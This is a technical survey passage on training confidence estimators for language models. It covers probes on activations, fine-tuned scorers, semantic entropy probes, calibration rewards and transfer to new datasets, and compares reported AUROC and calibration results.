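Adding activations raised AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and task, by 0.013 to 0.140, with a median of about 0.03. In every combination, this gain was larger than the gain from the best unsupervised measure to the grey-box estimator, which had a median of about 0.01. So most of the benefit of training came from the activations, although the white-box version's more flexible forest may account for some of it.

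Liu and colleagues also compared the middle layer with the last one, and the final token's activations with an average over all the answer's tokens. The four versions performed similarly, with the middle layer generally somewhat better. They attribute this to the last layer being more specialised in choosing the next token and less in summarising the whole text. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found a similar pattern in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Early layers predicted correctness poorly, performance levelled off around the midpoint, and the best layer usually lay between the midpoint and the end.

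Larger tool models also gave better predictions. Liu and colleagues kept the target model fixed and varied the tool model, which processes the target's answers. LLaMA2-13B gave better predictions for Gemma-7B's answers than LLaMA2-7B did, and Gemma-7B gave better predictions for the LLaMA models' answers than Gemma-2B did. Even Gemma-2B gave better predictions for LLaMA2-7B than LLaMA2-7B's own token probabilities did.

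### Does the estimator read the model or the text?

That last result is better explained by the tool model checking answers against facts it has learned than by the estimator detecting the target model's own uncertainty, which Gemma-2B has no access to. The same goes for the black-box estimator's AUROC of 0.925 on LLaMA2-7B's trivia answers, where the white-box estimator reached 0.897. If Gemma-7B has learned that Judi Dench was born in York, its activations can differ between "London" and "York", regardless of which model wrote the answer. Larger models have learned more trivia and should be better at checking answers.

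The white-box estimator can mark answers in the same way, so its success doesn't show that models have private information about their own reliability. Testing for that requires comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about the first model.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. The researchers then repeated the test without showing the answers, so that Qwen couldn't benefit from knowing more facts, and again found little sign that the models had special knowledge of their own correctness.

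Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such tests can hide an advantage of using a model's own activations. They trained probes on three models' representations of each question, taken before any model answered it. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. On full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe trained on one model's activations can do well at predicting another model's success by predicting the success of the model it was trained on.

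The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Each model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They still had no advantage on mathematics. The researchers suggest that the factual advantage reflects whether a particular model retrieves a particular fact from memory.

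That advantage is probably inflated. On these selected questions, the second model is right exactly when the first is wrong, so any signal about the second model's own success predicts the opposite of the first model's success and makes the second model's probe perform worse. This can only happen if models carry signals about their own success, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that they do.

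### Predicting success from the question alone

Liu and colleagues' results make it surprising that probes like these work at all. They trained an estimator on activations and probabilities from the question only, and it did worse than the grey-box estimator on every task. (They call the latter the black-box version in their text, but their chart shows the grey-box one.) Adding the question's activations to the answer's made little difference. They concluded that a model can't capture its uncertainty from the question without generating an answer.

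Cencerrado and colleagues seem to show the opposite. They recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and then averaged the activations separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong. The difference between the averages, $w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$, is a direction in the space of activations. The score of a new question is its position along that direction:

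$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. The method is cheap, and about 160 marked questions were enough for robust results. The table gives its AUROC on TriviaQA next to two alternatives. One is a classifier trained on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI embedding model, and the other is the target model's stated confidence.

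| Target model | Activation direction | Text embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.643 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.619 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.570 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.515 |

The two papers' findings can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. Liu and colleagues found question features weaker than answer features. Cencerrado and colleagues found question features useful when compared with guessing and with other predictions that don't use the answer. Only the claim that the question can't reveal the model's uncertainty has to be rejected, and Liu and colleagues' evidence for it is weak on MMLU. Their question features there included all five grey-box features, so an ideal estimator couldn't have done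 worse with them than with the grey-box features alone. The shortfall must come from how the estimator was fitted.

Some of the direction's accuracy probably comes from detecting question difficulty. For five of the six models, the text embedding predicted success on TriviaQA better than the activations did, although it contains nothing from inside the target model. Questions about obscure people are hard for most models, and a classifier can learn to recognize them from the text.

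Cencerrado and colleagues reply that the activations capture something more general. When they tested the TriviaQA-trained predictors on questions about cities, notable people and Olympic medals, the direction beat the text embedding in 17 of 18 comparisons. (Neither could predict success on school mathematics problems.) This is reasonable evidence, but the embedding classifiers used logistic regression and boosted trees, which are more flexible than a difference between two averages. They may therefore have overfitted to TriviaQA's topics, which would make them less accurate on new questions regardless of what the activations contain.

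*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty more directly. The models answered 62%, 33% and 20% of questions correctly in its three categories, and its strongest baseline takes the category into account. Adding activations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 2.4 percentage points over all questions but lowered it by 2.5 points on the obscure ones. Results varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data, so neither change is good evidence of an effect. The paper points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent. But the model itself determines whether it refuses to answer, so its late activations must encode that.

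### Comparing two answers to the same question

A researcher can also control for question difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and the test excluded any reasoning that had stated an answer by then.

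On the first set of questions, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the log-probabilities of the same tokens and 0.641 for a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and reasoning. On these numbers, the activations look far more informative than the text.

The gap closed when Kirin fine-tuned a stronger text-based model on the same words. This model, DeBERTa, is designed for classifying text, and it reached 0.770. That result was fragile. It dropped to 0.523 when Kirin graded each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, while the probe stayed at 0.777. But a text-based model matched the probe again in the later tests.

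Difficulty explained much of the rest. Kirin generated 1,164 new questions and gave the baseline six facts about each, such as the length of the proof. This baseline, which combined the log-probabilities with the six facts, reached 0.681, and the activations alone reached 0.683. Combining everything gave 0.734, which was 0.053 above the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The baseline was a little too strong for a practical comparison, because one of the six facts was which option was correct.

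When Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was detecting more than the question's difficulty. The simple word classifier did equally well, at 75%. In most pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the response than the right one. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. The probe and the classifier may both be detecting signs in the early tokens that the model is reaching a conclusion too soon, and those signs are visible in the text as well as in the activations.

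The within-question result may also be specific to this setting. On school mathematics, and on an earlier version of the same model, the intervals were too wide to distinguish the probe from guessing.

### A direction from fifty examples

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, built the comparison between right and wrong answers into the probe itself. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they ran the model on the question with its correct answer, and again with each incorrect answer. They then took the difference in activations,

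$$d_i=a_i-\frac{b_{i1}+\dots+b_{iK}}{K},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation vector at the final token when question $i$ has its correct answer, and $b_{i1},\dots,b_{iK}$ are the vectors for its $K$ incorrect answers, all scaled to length 1. Averaging the 50 differences gives a direction. To answer a new question, the software scores each option by its position along the direction and picks the highest. Because every difference compares answers to one question, the question's difficulty largely cancels out.

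The subtraction matters, because comparing the correct answer with no answer at all gave a very consistent direction that was nearly useless for choosing answers. That direction mostly reflected the addition of an answer to the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-2B chose correctly 27.6% of the time with this version and 66.5% with the version above. The best layers were a little beyond the middle of the network, as in the other studies.

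The paper suggests that models contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect. Its main evidence is a comparison with log-probability scoring, which picks the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability. On the science questions, this method scored 44.4% with Gemma-2-2B, about 22 points below the direction. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the direction scored 38 to 52 points higher than log-probability scoring across five models. When the researchers used the direction to judge single answers instead of choosing between options, its AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability scoring.

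These leads may overstate how much information the outputs lack, because log-probability scoring can penalise a correct option for being long or oddly worded. Listing the options with letters and asking the model to choose one avoids this penalty. Some of what looks like hidden knowledge might therefore appear in the outputs if the question were asked in a better format.

### How much remains after a strong baseline

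In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined one case of apparent hidden knowledge in detail. They asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. They had altered half of the conclusions to make them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for types of argument absent from the probe's training data.

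The model seems to encode the correct answer without outputting it. The researchers also looked at the scores the model computes for "yes" and "no" just before it answers. The difference between the two scores had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. This difference was correctly lower for invalid conclusions, but never low enough to produce a "no". Shifting the cut-off by a single constant raised accuracy to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.989 and the difference in scores had one of 0.980, so the activations added almost nothing.

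The activations did improve the prediction on a harder task, which asked where an ant ends up after a few moves on a grid. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the difference in scores reached 0.59. On long paths, which the model couldn't follow, neither was much better than guessing.

Villuri and colleagues also tested ordinary question answering, the setting closest to Liu and colleagues' work. There, ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat the probes on new data. They also found that crude rules for marking answers can create a signal that probes pick up but that is unrelated to truth. Liu and colleagues' word-counting rule is one of these, which adds to the doubt about how much of their estimators' lead reflects correctness.

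Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what activations add to a baseline estimator that already uses the prompt, the answer's text and format, the token scores, and the agreement between repeated answers. They tested it on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using cybersecurity questions.

In one task, the models had to recall the catalogue number of a known weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. Activations raised AUROC by at most about 0.004. There was little room for improvement, since knowing which number Qwen had written was enough for an AUROC of 0.983. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. The Llama gain shrank to 0.039 when the baseline also read the model's full response, so about a third of it had come from text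 the first baseline hadn't seen.

Liang and colleagues ran a similar test on general knowledge. Their baseline used token probabilities and the meanings of 20 sampled answers. The table shows the baseline's AUROC before and after they added hidden activations. PopQA, like TriviaQA, tests recall of facts.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B before post-training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
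| TriviaQA | 0.884 → 0.908 | 0.893 → 0.897 | 0.894 → 0.899 |
| PopQA | 0.929 → 0.965 | 0.906 → 0.912 | 0.899 → 0.907 |
| MMLU | 0.803 → 0.807 | 0.800 → 0.797 | 0.773 → 0.774 |

The median gain is 0.005, well below the 0.03 gap between Liu and colleagues' white-box and grey-box estimators. Both large gains are in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, which shows almost no gain before post-training. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the activations. One model is too few to be sure, and the instruction-tuned Llama model doesn't follow the pattern.

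Activations are more useful than these averages suggest, for two reasons. Liang and colleagues found that they help most with confident errors, which a filter based on token probabilities lets through. They also take less compute, because the baseline in the table needs 20 extra answers to every question, whereas a probe needs only one pass through the model. A developer who lacks the compute for the extra answers therefore has more to gain from activations than one who already has them.

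## Other ways to train a confidence estimator

Liu and colleagues' random forest and the probes discussed so far leave the language model unchanged, and most learn from answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Other methods retrain the language model, replace the marks with labels that are easier to obtain, use only text, or score unfinished reasoning. These choices affect how many labels a developer needs and how much computation each new answer takes.

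### Fine-tuning the language model on graded answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they could answer a trivia question. They added an output head, a small extra layer that turns the activations at the question's last token into an estimate of the chance that the model's answer will be right, and trained it together with the rest of the model. Like semantic entropy, this estimate depends only on the question.

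The researchers produced labels by having the model answer each question 30 times. If it answered a question correctly 20 times, that question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". Training with cross-entropy then pushes the prediction towards 2/3, the share of right answers. That share doesn't always reflect knowledge. Owain Evans pointed out to them that a model can name a composite number between 1 and 100 about 75% of the time by picking at random.

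On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. This AUROC measures how well the scores separate questions the model usually gets right from the rest, so it isn't comparable with an AUROC for single answers. The score also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, adding a Wikipedia article about Idaho's to the prompt raised the score from 18% to 78%.

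Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether the score reflected the model's own knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. They took two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data and trained each to predict both its own success and the other's. The second model predicted its own success better than the first model did (AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but both predicted the first model's success equally well. Tests by Ashuach and colleagues in 2026 gave firmer evidence of such self-knowledge on factual questions.

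Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, scored particular answers instead of questions and made the training cheaper. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant and $r$, which they set to 8, limits the rank of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The input to the corrected model is a question, an answer and a prompt asking whether the answer is correct. The model's probability for "yes" is the confidence score. Switching the correction off restores the original model, so its answers don't change.

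The training data were about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets, and each training run took one to three GPU-days. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler baselines, and the gains slowed after about 5,000. The researchers also added a penalty for drifting from the original model's token probabilities. Across six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the penalty barely changed average AUROC (0.702 without it, 0.716 with it) but cut average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108.

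The fine-tuned estimators outperformed prompting and sampling on MMLU, with both multiple-choice and free-text answers. They also did well on 62 easy programming problems, although their training data didn't include programming. On these problems, the estimator for Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.662 for asking the unmodified model whether its solution was correct. Both figures are rough because only 17 of the 62 solutions were correct.

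Kapoor et al. conclude that a probe on a frozen model isn't good enough for free-text answers. But their probe used only the last layer, and both Liu et al. and Cencerrado et al. found that layers nearer the middle generally worked better. A probe on one of those layers might have performed somewhat better.

To test what the fine-tuned estimator had learned, the researchers replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong one but kept the original marks, so the estimator could learn only which questions the target model tends to get wrong. It still did about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than an estimator trained on the real answers, which must therefore use the answer as well as the question. *Generalized Correctness Models* later applied this kind of fine-tuning to much larger models.

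In *InternalInspector I2*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) kept LLaMA-2-7B frozen and built a larger classifier. It takes as input the activations of every layer and the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward components. A contrastive loss pulls together the classifier's representations of cases with the same mark and pushes apart those with different marks. On TriviaQA, the classifier had an ECE of 0.073, compared with 0.163 for SAPLMA, a classifier that uses only the final activations.

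With a cut-off of 0.5, Beigi and colleagues' classifier judged 75.1% of the TriviaQA answers correctly, against 59.6% for SAPLMA. Without the contrastive loss, its accuracy fell to 62.7%, so most of the improvement came from the loss rather than the extra layers. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off can be misleading. For example, one baseline, in which the model judged its own answers, was right only 30.7% of the time, but reversing its verdicts would have raised that to 69.3%. Beigi and colleagues didn't compare their classifier with one that reads only the text. That kind of baseline shrank or removed the advantage of activations in Villuri and colleagues' and Li and colleagues' 2026 tests.

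### Learning from disagreement instead of marks

Correctness marks can be expensive, particularly in fields where only experts can grade an answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided them by training probes to predict semantic entropy, which requires only the model's own answers. For each training question, they recorded the activations for one answer, sampled ten more answers and computed the entropy over their meanings. They then split the entropies $H_j$ into low and high at the threshold that minimises

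$$\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2,$$

where $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the averages on either side of the threshold $\gamma$. A logistic regression learns to predict from the activations which side a question falls on. Training took 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for full sentences. A new question needs no extra answers, and a version that reads the activations before the model starts to answer works nearly as well at predicting entropy.

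The researchers compared these entropy probes with probes trained on correctness marks, using four question-answering datasets and models ranging in size from Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) to Llama-3-70B. When the test questions came from the training datasets, both kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favor of the correctness probes to 0.028 in favor of the entropy probes. The entropy probes' clearest advantage was on datasets they hadn't been trained on. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly was more accurate than either kind of probe.

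Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is an easier target because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. Their probes predicted entropy better than the other probes predicted correctness, which supports this. An experiment with Llama-2-7B also suggests that the probe's predictions track the model's uncertainty and not just the difficulty of the topic. Adding a passage that contained the answer cut the average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had no such passages.

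The probe is trained to predict entropy, so it shares entropy's weaknesses. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the entropy is low and the probe learns to rate the question as low-risk. The probe also outputs the probability of high entropy, so a developer needs some answers marked right or wrong to convert this into the probability of a correct answer. *SEReDeEP* (2025) uses semantic entropy probes in a detector for errors in answers based on retrieved documents. It reports that using a probe instead of repeated sampling loses about 10% of precision.

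### Comparing sampled answers

A user who sees only a model's text can't probe its activations, but can ask it the same question repeatedly. In *SIMBA UQ*, Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) sampled 30 answers per question, five at each of six temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choices are). They then trained a random forest whose only inputs were an answer's similarities to the other 29 answers.

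They measured similarity with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. It works on computer code as well as prose, but it ignores meaning. "York" and "She was born in York" have a similarity of 0.2, while "She was born in York" and "She was born in London" have a similarity of 0.67. A trained classifier can partly compensate by learning which patterns of similarity tend to occur with correct answers.

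On CoQA with Llama 3.3 70B, the forest reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for an answer's average similarity to the others. Its calibration error, computed with bins that each hold the same number of answers, was 0.041, compared with 0.272 for average similarity. AUROC improved much less on some other tasks, from 0.63 to 0.65 for the same model's summaries of conversations and from 0.68 to 0.69 for Code Llama 34B's database queries. Adding the target model's token probabilities did not change the forest's AUROC in any of the six combinations of model and dataset in the main comparison.

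Bhattacharjya and colleagues also tried a Bayesian formula with only five parameters to learn. It starts with the share $p_0$ of correct answers in the training data and updates the odds for each similarity $s_k$:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid s)}{P(\text{incorrect}\mid s)}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\prod_{k}\frac{P(s_k\mid\text{correct})}{P(s_k\mid\text{incorrect})}.$$

This reached an AUROC of 0.90 on CoQA, almost as good as the forest, but it was badly calibrated on other tasks, probably because it treats the similarities as independent evidence. If each of 29 similarities favors "correct" by 1.2 to 1, the formula multiplies the odds by about 200, even if the 29 answers are near-copies of one another.

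The way answers were marked may also have affected the CoQA results. When the researchers picked the answer that each method scored highest for each question, the forest's choice was marked correct 37% of the time and average similarity's choice 27%. Both figures are low for a 70-billion-parameter model with the relevant passage in its prompt. To be marked correct, an answer had to score above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which rewards long word sequences shared with the reference answer. Like Liu and colleagues' estimators, the forest may have learned some of the marking rule's mistakes, such as marking correct answers wrong because they were full sentences. The methods ranked much the same by calibration error with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, which is some reassurance about calibration, but the marking could still have affected the AUROC results.

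The method trains on half of each dataset and needs 30 answers to every new question, so using it takes more compute than any other design here. *Assessing Confidence in Large Language Models by Classifying Task Correctness* tests the same kind of classifier on six datasets and also finds that it is better calibrated than the closest baselines.

### Training a model to state its uncertainty

Sampling is unnecessary if a model can reliably state its confidence as a number. Kadavath and colleagues tried training models to write a percentage but saw no major benefit in early experiments. Researchers have recently returned to the idea using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that earned high rewards. Reasoning models usually earn a reward only for correct answers, which encourages them to guess when unsure.

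Damani and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, the model finishes its reasoning with an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward adds a *proper scoring rule* to the usual reward for correctness. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is highest when $q$ equals the true chance of being right. With the Brier score, the reward is

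$$z-(q-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance is $p$, the best choice is $q=p$, and the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This grows with $p$, so giving the likeliest answer also pays best.

Some proper scoring rules lack this second property. If the reward used log loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5-\ln 2\approx-0.19$ on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0, so the model would earn more by deliberately answering wrong.

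Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, used a different target and had the model judge answers it had already written, so the training couldn't affect the answers. They first sampled several answers to each training question and measured how widely their meanings were spread, using an entropy that is zero when all the answers match. They then used marked answers to convert this entropy into a chance $u_{\text{cal}}$ that the answer is wrong. Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about an answer and state an uncertainty $u$, with the reward

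$$1-\max(0.05,\,|u-u_{\text{cal}}|).$$

The table gives results on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions.

| Version of the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.420 | 0.519 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 |
| Trained with a Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 |
| Trained with the entropy reward | 0.072 | 0.815 |

The entropy reward gave much better calibration, but the Brier reward gave slightly better discrimination (AUROC). The difference in discrimination makes sense because the Brier reward depends on whether each answer is right, while the entropy target is the same for every answer to a question.

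The Brier version's weaker calibration is more surprising, since accurate probabilities earn the highest Brier reward on average. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), may be responsible. It generates several judgments of the same answer and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The answer is either right or wrong, so the highest reward always goes to the judgment closest to 0 or the one closest to 1. Standard GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within the group, which removes information about how much the rewards differed. If 70% of similar answers are wrong, training raises the stated uncertainty in 70% of groups and lowers it about as strongly in the other 30%, so it drifts past 0.7 towards 1. The entropy reward avoids this problem because its target is a fixed number for each question.

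Jenane and colleagues tested only one model, and their comparison omits the converted entropy, which would show how much accuracy the model loses by stating a number instead of sampling. Other work from 2026 varies the reward. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also trains stated confidence with a proper-scoring reward and examines how this changes the model's hidden activations. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence stated both during the reasoning and with the final answer.

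*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards agreement among a model's correct answers and disagreement among its incorrect ones, instead of training the model to state its confidence as a number. This makes semantic entropy a better predictor of correctness. The paper reports improvements in both ECE and AUROC, but a user has to sample several answers to compute the entropy.

### Predicting the outcome of unfinished reasoning

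Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, so an early warning of a wrong answer could save computation or prompt a correction. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) paused Qwen3 models partway through mathematics problems and had them write a question about what was missing or uncertain. A probe read the final-layer activations before and after this question and predicted how often the model would reach the right answer. The training set contained only 100 grade-school and 15 competition problems.

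The probe worked better with activations from both before and after the question than with either alone. Its Brier score improved from 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.121 for the 14-billion-parameter one, but these scores are weak evidence of discrimination because the problems were easy for the models. If a model solves 90% of problems, always predicting 0.9 gives a Brier score of 0.09. The models were also less accurate on problems where the probe's predictions varied more from one sampled question to another, which is more convincing evidence.

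Luo and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to intervene. If the predicted chance of success was 0.6 or less, a "teacher" answered the model's question and the model rewrote the step. In most tests the teacher was another copy of the same model. The interventions were as likely to make a correct attempt wrong as to correct a wrong one. For the 4-billion-parameter model without extended reasoning, accuracy rose from 90.6% to 93.1% on the grade-school problems and fell from 86.6% to 85.6% on the competition problems, but both changes are within the margin of error.

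Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used harder mathematics problems and a stronger baseline. They trained a probe on the activations at each step of a Qwen3 model's reasoning to predict whether the final answer was right. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or changed direction, reached 0.78 and 0.77 respectively. The probe's lead is real but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that a probe used information in the activations.

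### Locating the step where reasoning fails

Knowing that an attempt will fail doesn't reveal where it went wrong. To define the faulty step, Subhnil and colleagues restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt and counted how often it reached the right answer. Let $V_t$ be the chance of success when the model continues from step $t$. The best chance still available at that step or later in the same attempt is

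$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'},$$

and the faulty step is the first at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. If a sign error halfway through ruins an otherwise sound solution, $V_t^*$ is high before the error and near zero afterwards. Some attempts have no such step, either because the model could hardly ever solve the problem or because it could still have recovered at every point tested.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the correctness probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the failed attempts that had become unrecoverable partway through, but to only 47% of those that remained recoverable. A system that retries low-scoring attempts would therefore miss most of those that a faulty step had made unrecoverable. Another probe, trained on the success rates from the restarts, used the same activations but ranked the two groups in the opposite order, so the activations alone don't determine the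 pattern.

To locate the faulty step, the researchers trained a probe on completed attempts in which that step was labelled. They compared it with a length rule, which always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through the attempt. This rule is hard to beat because faulty steps tend to come late, typically about 70% of the way through for the smaller model. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the label. On 2,289 attempts by the smaller model, the probe did not beat the length rule in any of the ten training runs. The average of five probes beat it in one of two configurations. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates success rates, and it did worse than the length rule in all five runs.

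The activations may still contain the step's location. For about half of the attempts, the activations recorded for the final step came from an earlier one. The labels are also noisy, because each tested point had only 4 to 16 restarts. Even if one continuation in five succeeds, eight restarts will all fail about 17% of the time. Restarting the model is a more direct way to find the step, but it takes far more compute than a probe. In a replay of stored results, a search came within two steps of the labelled step in 80.4% of cases, though it used the same restarts that had defined the labels.

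### Comparing the designs

The results below come from different models and questions, so each should be read against its own baseline.

| Design | What it learns from | Extra work for a new answer | Access needed | Result and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned question scorer (Kadavath and colleagues) | 30 marked answers per question | One pass through the model | Weights | AUROC 0.864; guessing 0.5 |
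| Fine-tuned answer scorer (Kapoor and colleagues) | About 20,000 marked answers; 1,000 already help | One pass | Weights of the scoring model, text of the target model | AUROC 0.851 on programming; asking the model 0.662 |
| All-layer classifier (Beigi and colleagues) | Marked answers | A small classifier | Activations | ECE 0.073; final-layer classifier 0.163 |
| Semantic entropy probe (Kossen and colleagues) | 1,000–2,000 examples, no marks | Almost none | Activations | AUROC within 0.03 of a probe trained on marks |
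| Similarity classifier (Bhattacharjya and colleagues) | Marks for half of each dataset | 30 sampled answers | Text | AUROC 0.91 on CoQA; average similarity 0.83 |
| Stated uncertainty (Jenane and colleagues) | Entropy of sampled answers, plus marks to convert it | A passage of reasoning | Weights | ECE 0.072; untrained model 0.420 |
| Midway prediction (Luo and colleagues) | Repeated attempts at 115 problems | One generated question | Activations | Brier score 0.121 for the largest model; always predicting 0.9 would score 0.09 at 90% accuracy |
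| Prediction from a reasoning trace (Subhnil and colleagues) | Marked final answers | A small probe | Activations | AUROC 0.81; text features 0.77–0.78 |
| Locating the faulty step (Subhnil and colleagues) | Restarts from many points in each failed attempt | A small probe | Activations | Beat the length rule in 0 of 10 runs |

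## Whether a trained estimator works on new kinds of questions

Most of the results so far come from test questions that closely resemble the training questions. A developer who trains an estimator on trivia and then uses it on customers' questions faces a *distribution shift*, a difference between the questions the estimator learned from and those it has to score. The shift may be only a change of subject, such as from multiple-choice law questions to multiple-choice physics questions. A new dataset for the same task is usually a bigger change, because its answers may differ in length and style. A change of task, such as from summarizing news articles to answering questions, is bigger still.

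### New subjects and new datasets

Liu and colleagues tested whether an estimator works on new subjects by splitting MMLU's 57 subjects into groups of 40 and 17, training on one group and testing on the other. The white-box estimator scored only 0.003 to 0.025 lower in AUROC than one trained on the test group's own subjects. It still beat the best unsupervised measure in all six cases, by about 0.08 for Gemma-7B but by less than 0.01 for LLaMA2-7B.

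They trained the estimator on CoQA's questions about passages and tested it on TriviaQA's recall questions, then did the reverse. The table gives the AUROC.

| Target model | Test dataset | White-box, same training dataset | White-box, other training dataset | Grey-box, other training dataset | Best unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | TriviaQA | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-7B | CoQA | 0.762 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.725 |
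| LLaMA2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.897 | 0.881 | 0.801 | 0.773 |
| LLaMA2-7B | CoQA | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.623 | 0.603 |
| LLaMA3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.853 |
| LLaMA3-8B | CoQA | 0.769 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.716 |

On a new dataset, the white-box estimator's advantage over the best unsupervised measure nearly disappears for the two stronger models, Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The difference in AUROC was 0.020 to 0.053 with matching training data, but is −0.001 to 0.010 after the change of dataset, which is about the size of the sampling error. Adding activations to the grey-box features also helps less, with the gain falling from 0.013–0.032 to at most 0.011. The estimator keeps a large lead only for LLaMA2-7B, whose unsupervised measures were unusually poor to begin with. Liu and colleagues call their method robust, and the white-box estimator's own AUROC never falls by more than 0.044.

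A developer with access to Gemma-7B's or LLaMA3-8B's token probabilities would therefore gain almost nothing from an estimator trained on the other dataset. For a developer who sees only text, the alternative is semantic entropy. The transferred black-box estimator scored higher than semantic entropy on CoQA for all three models, but lower on TriviaQA for Gemma-7B (0.842 versus 0.847) and LLaMA3-8B (0.813 versus 0.826).

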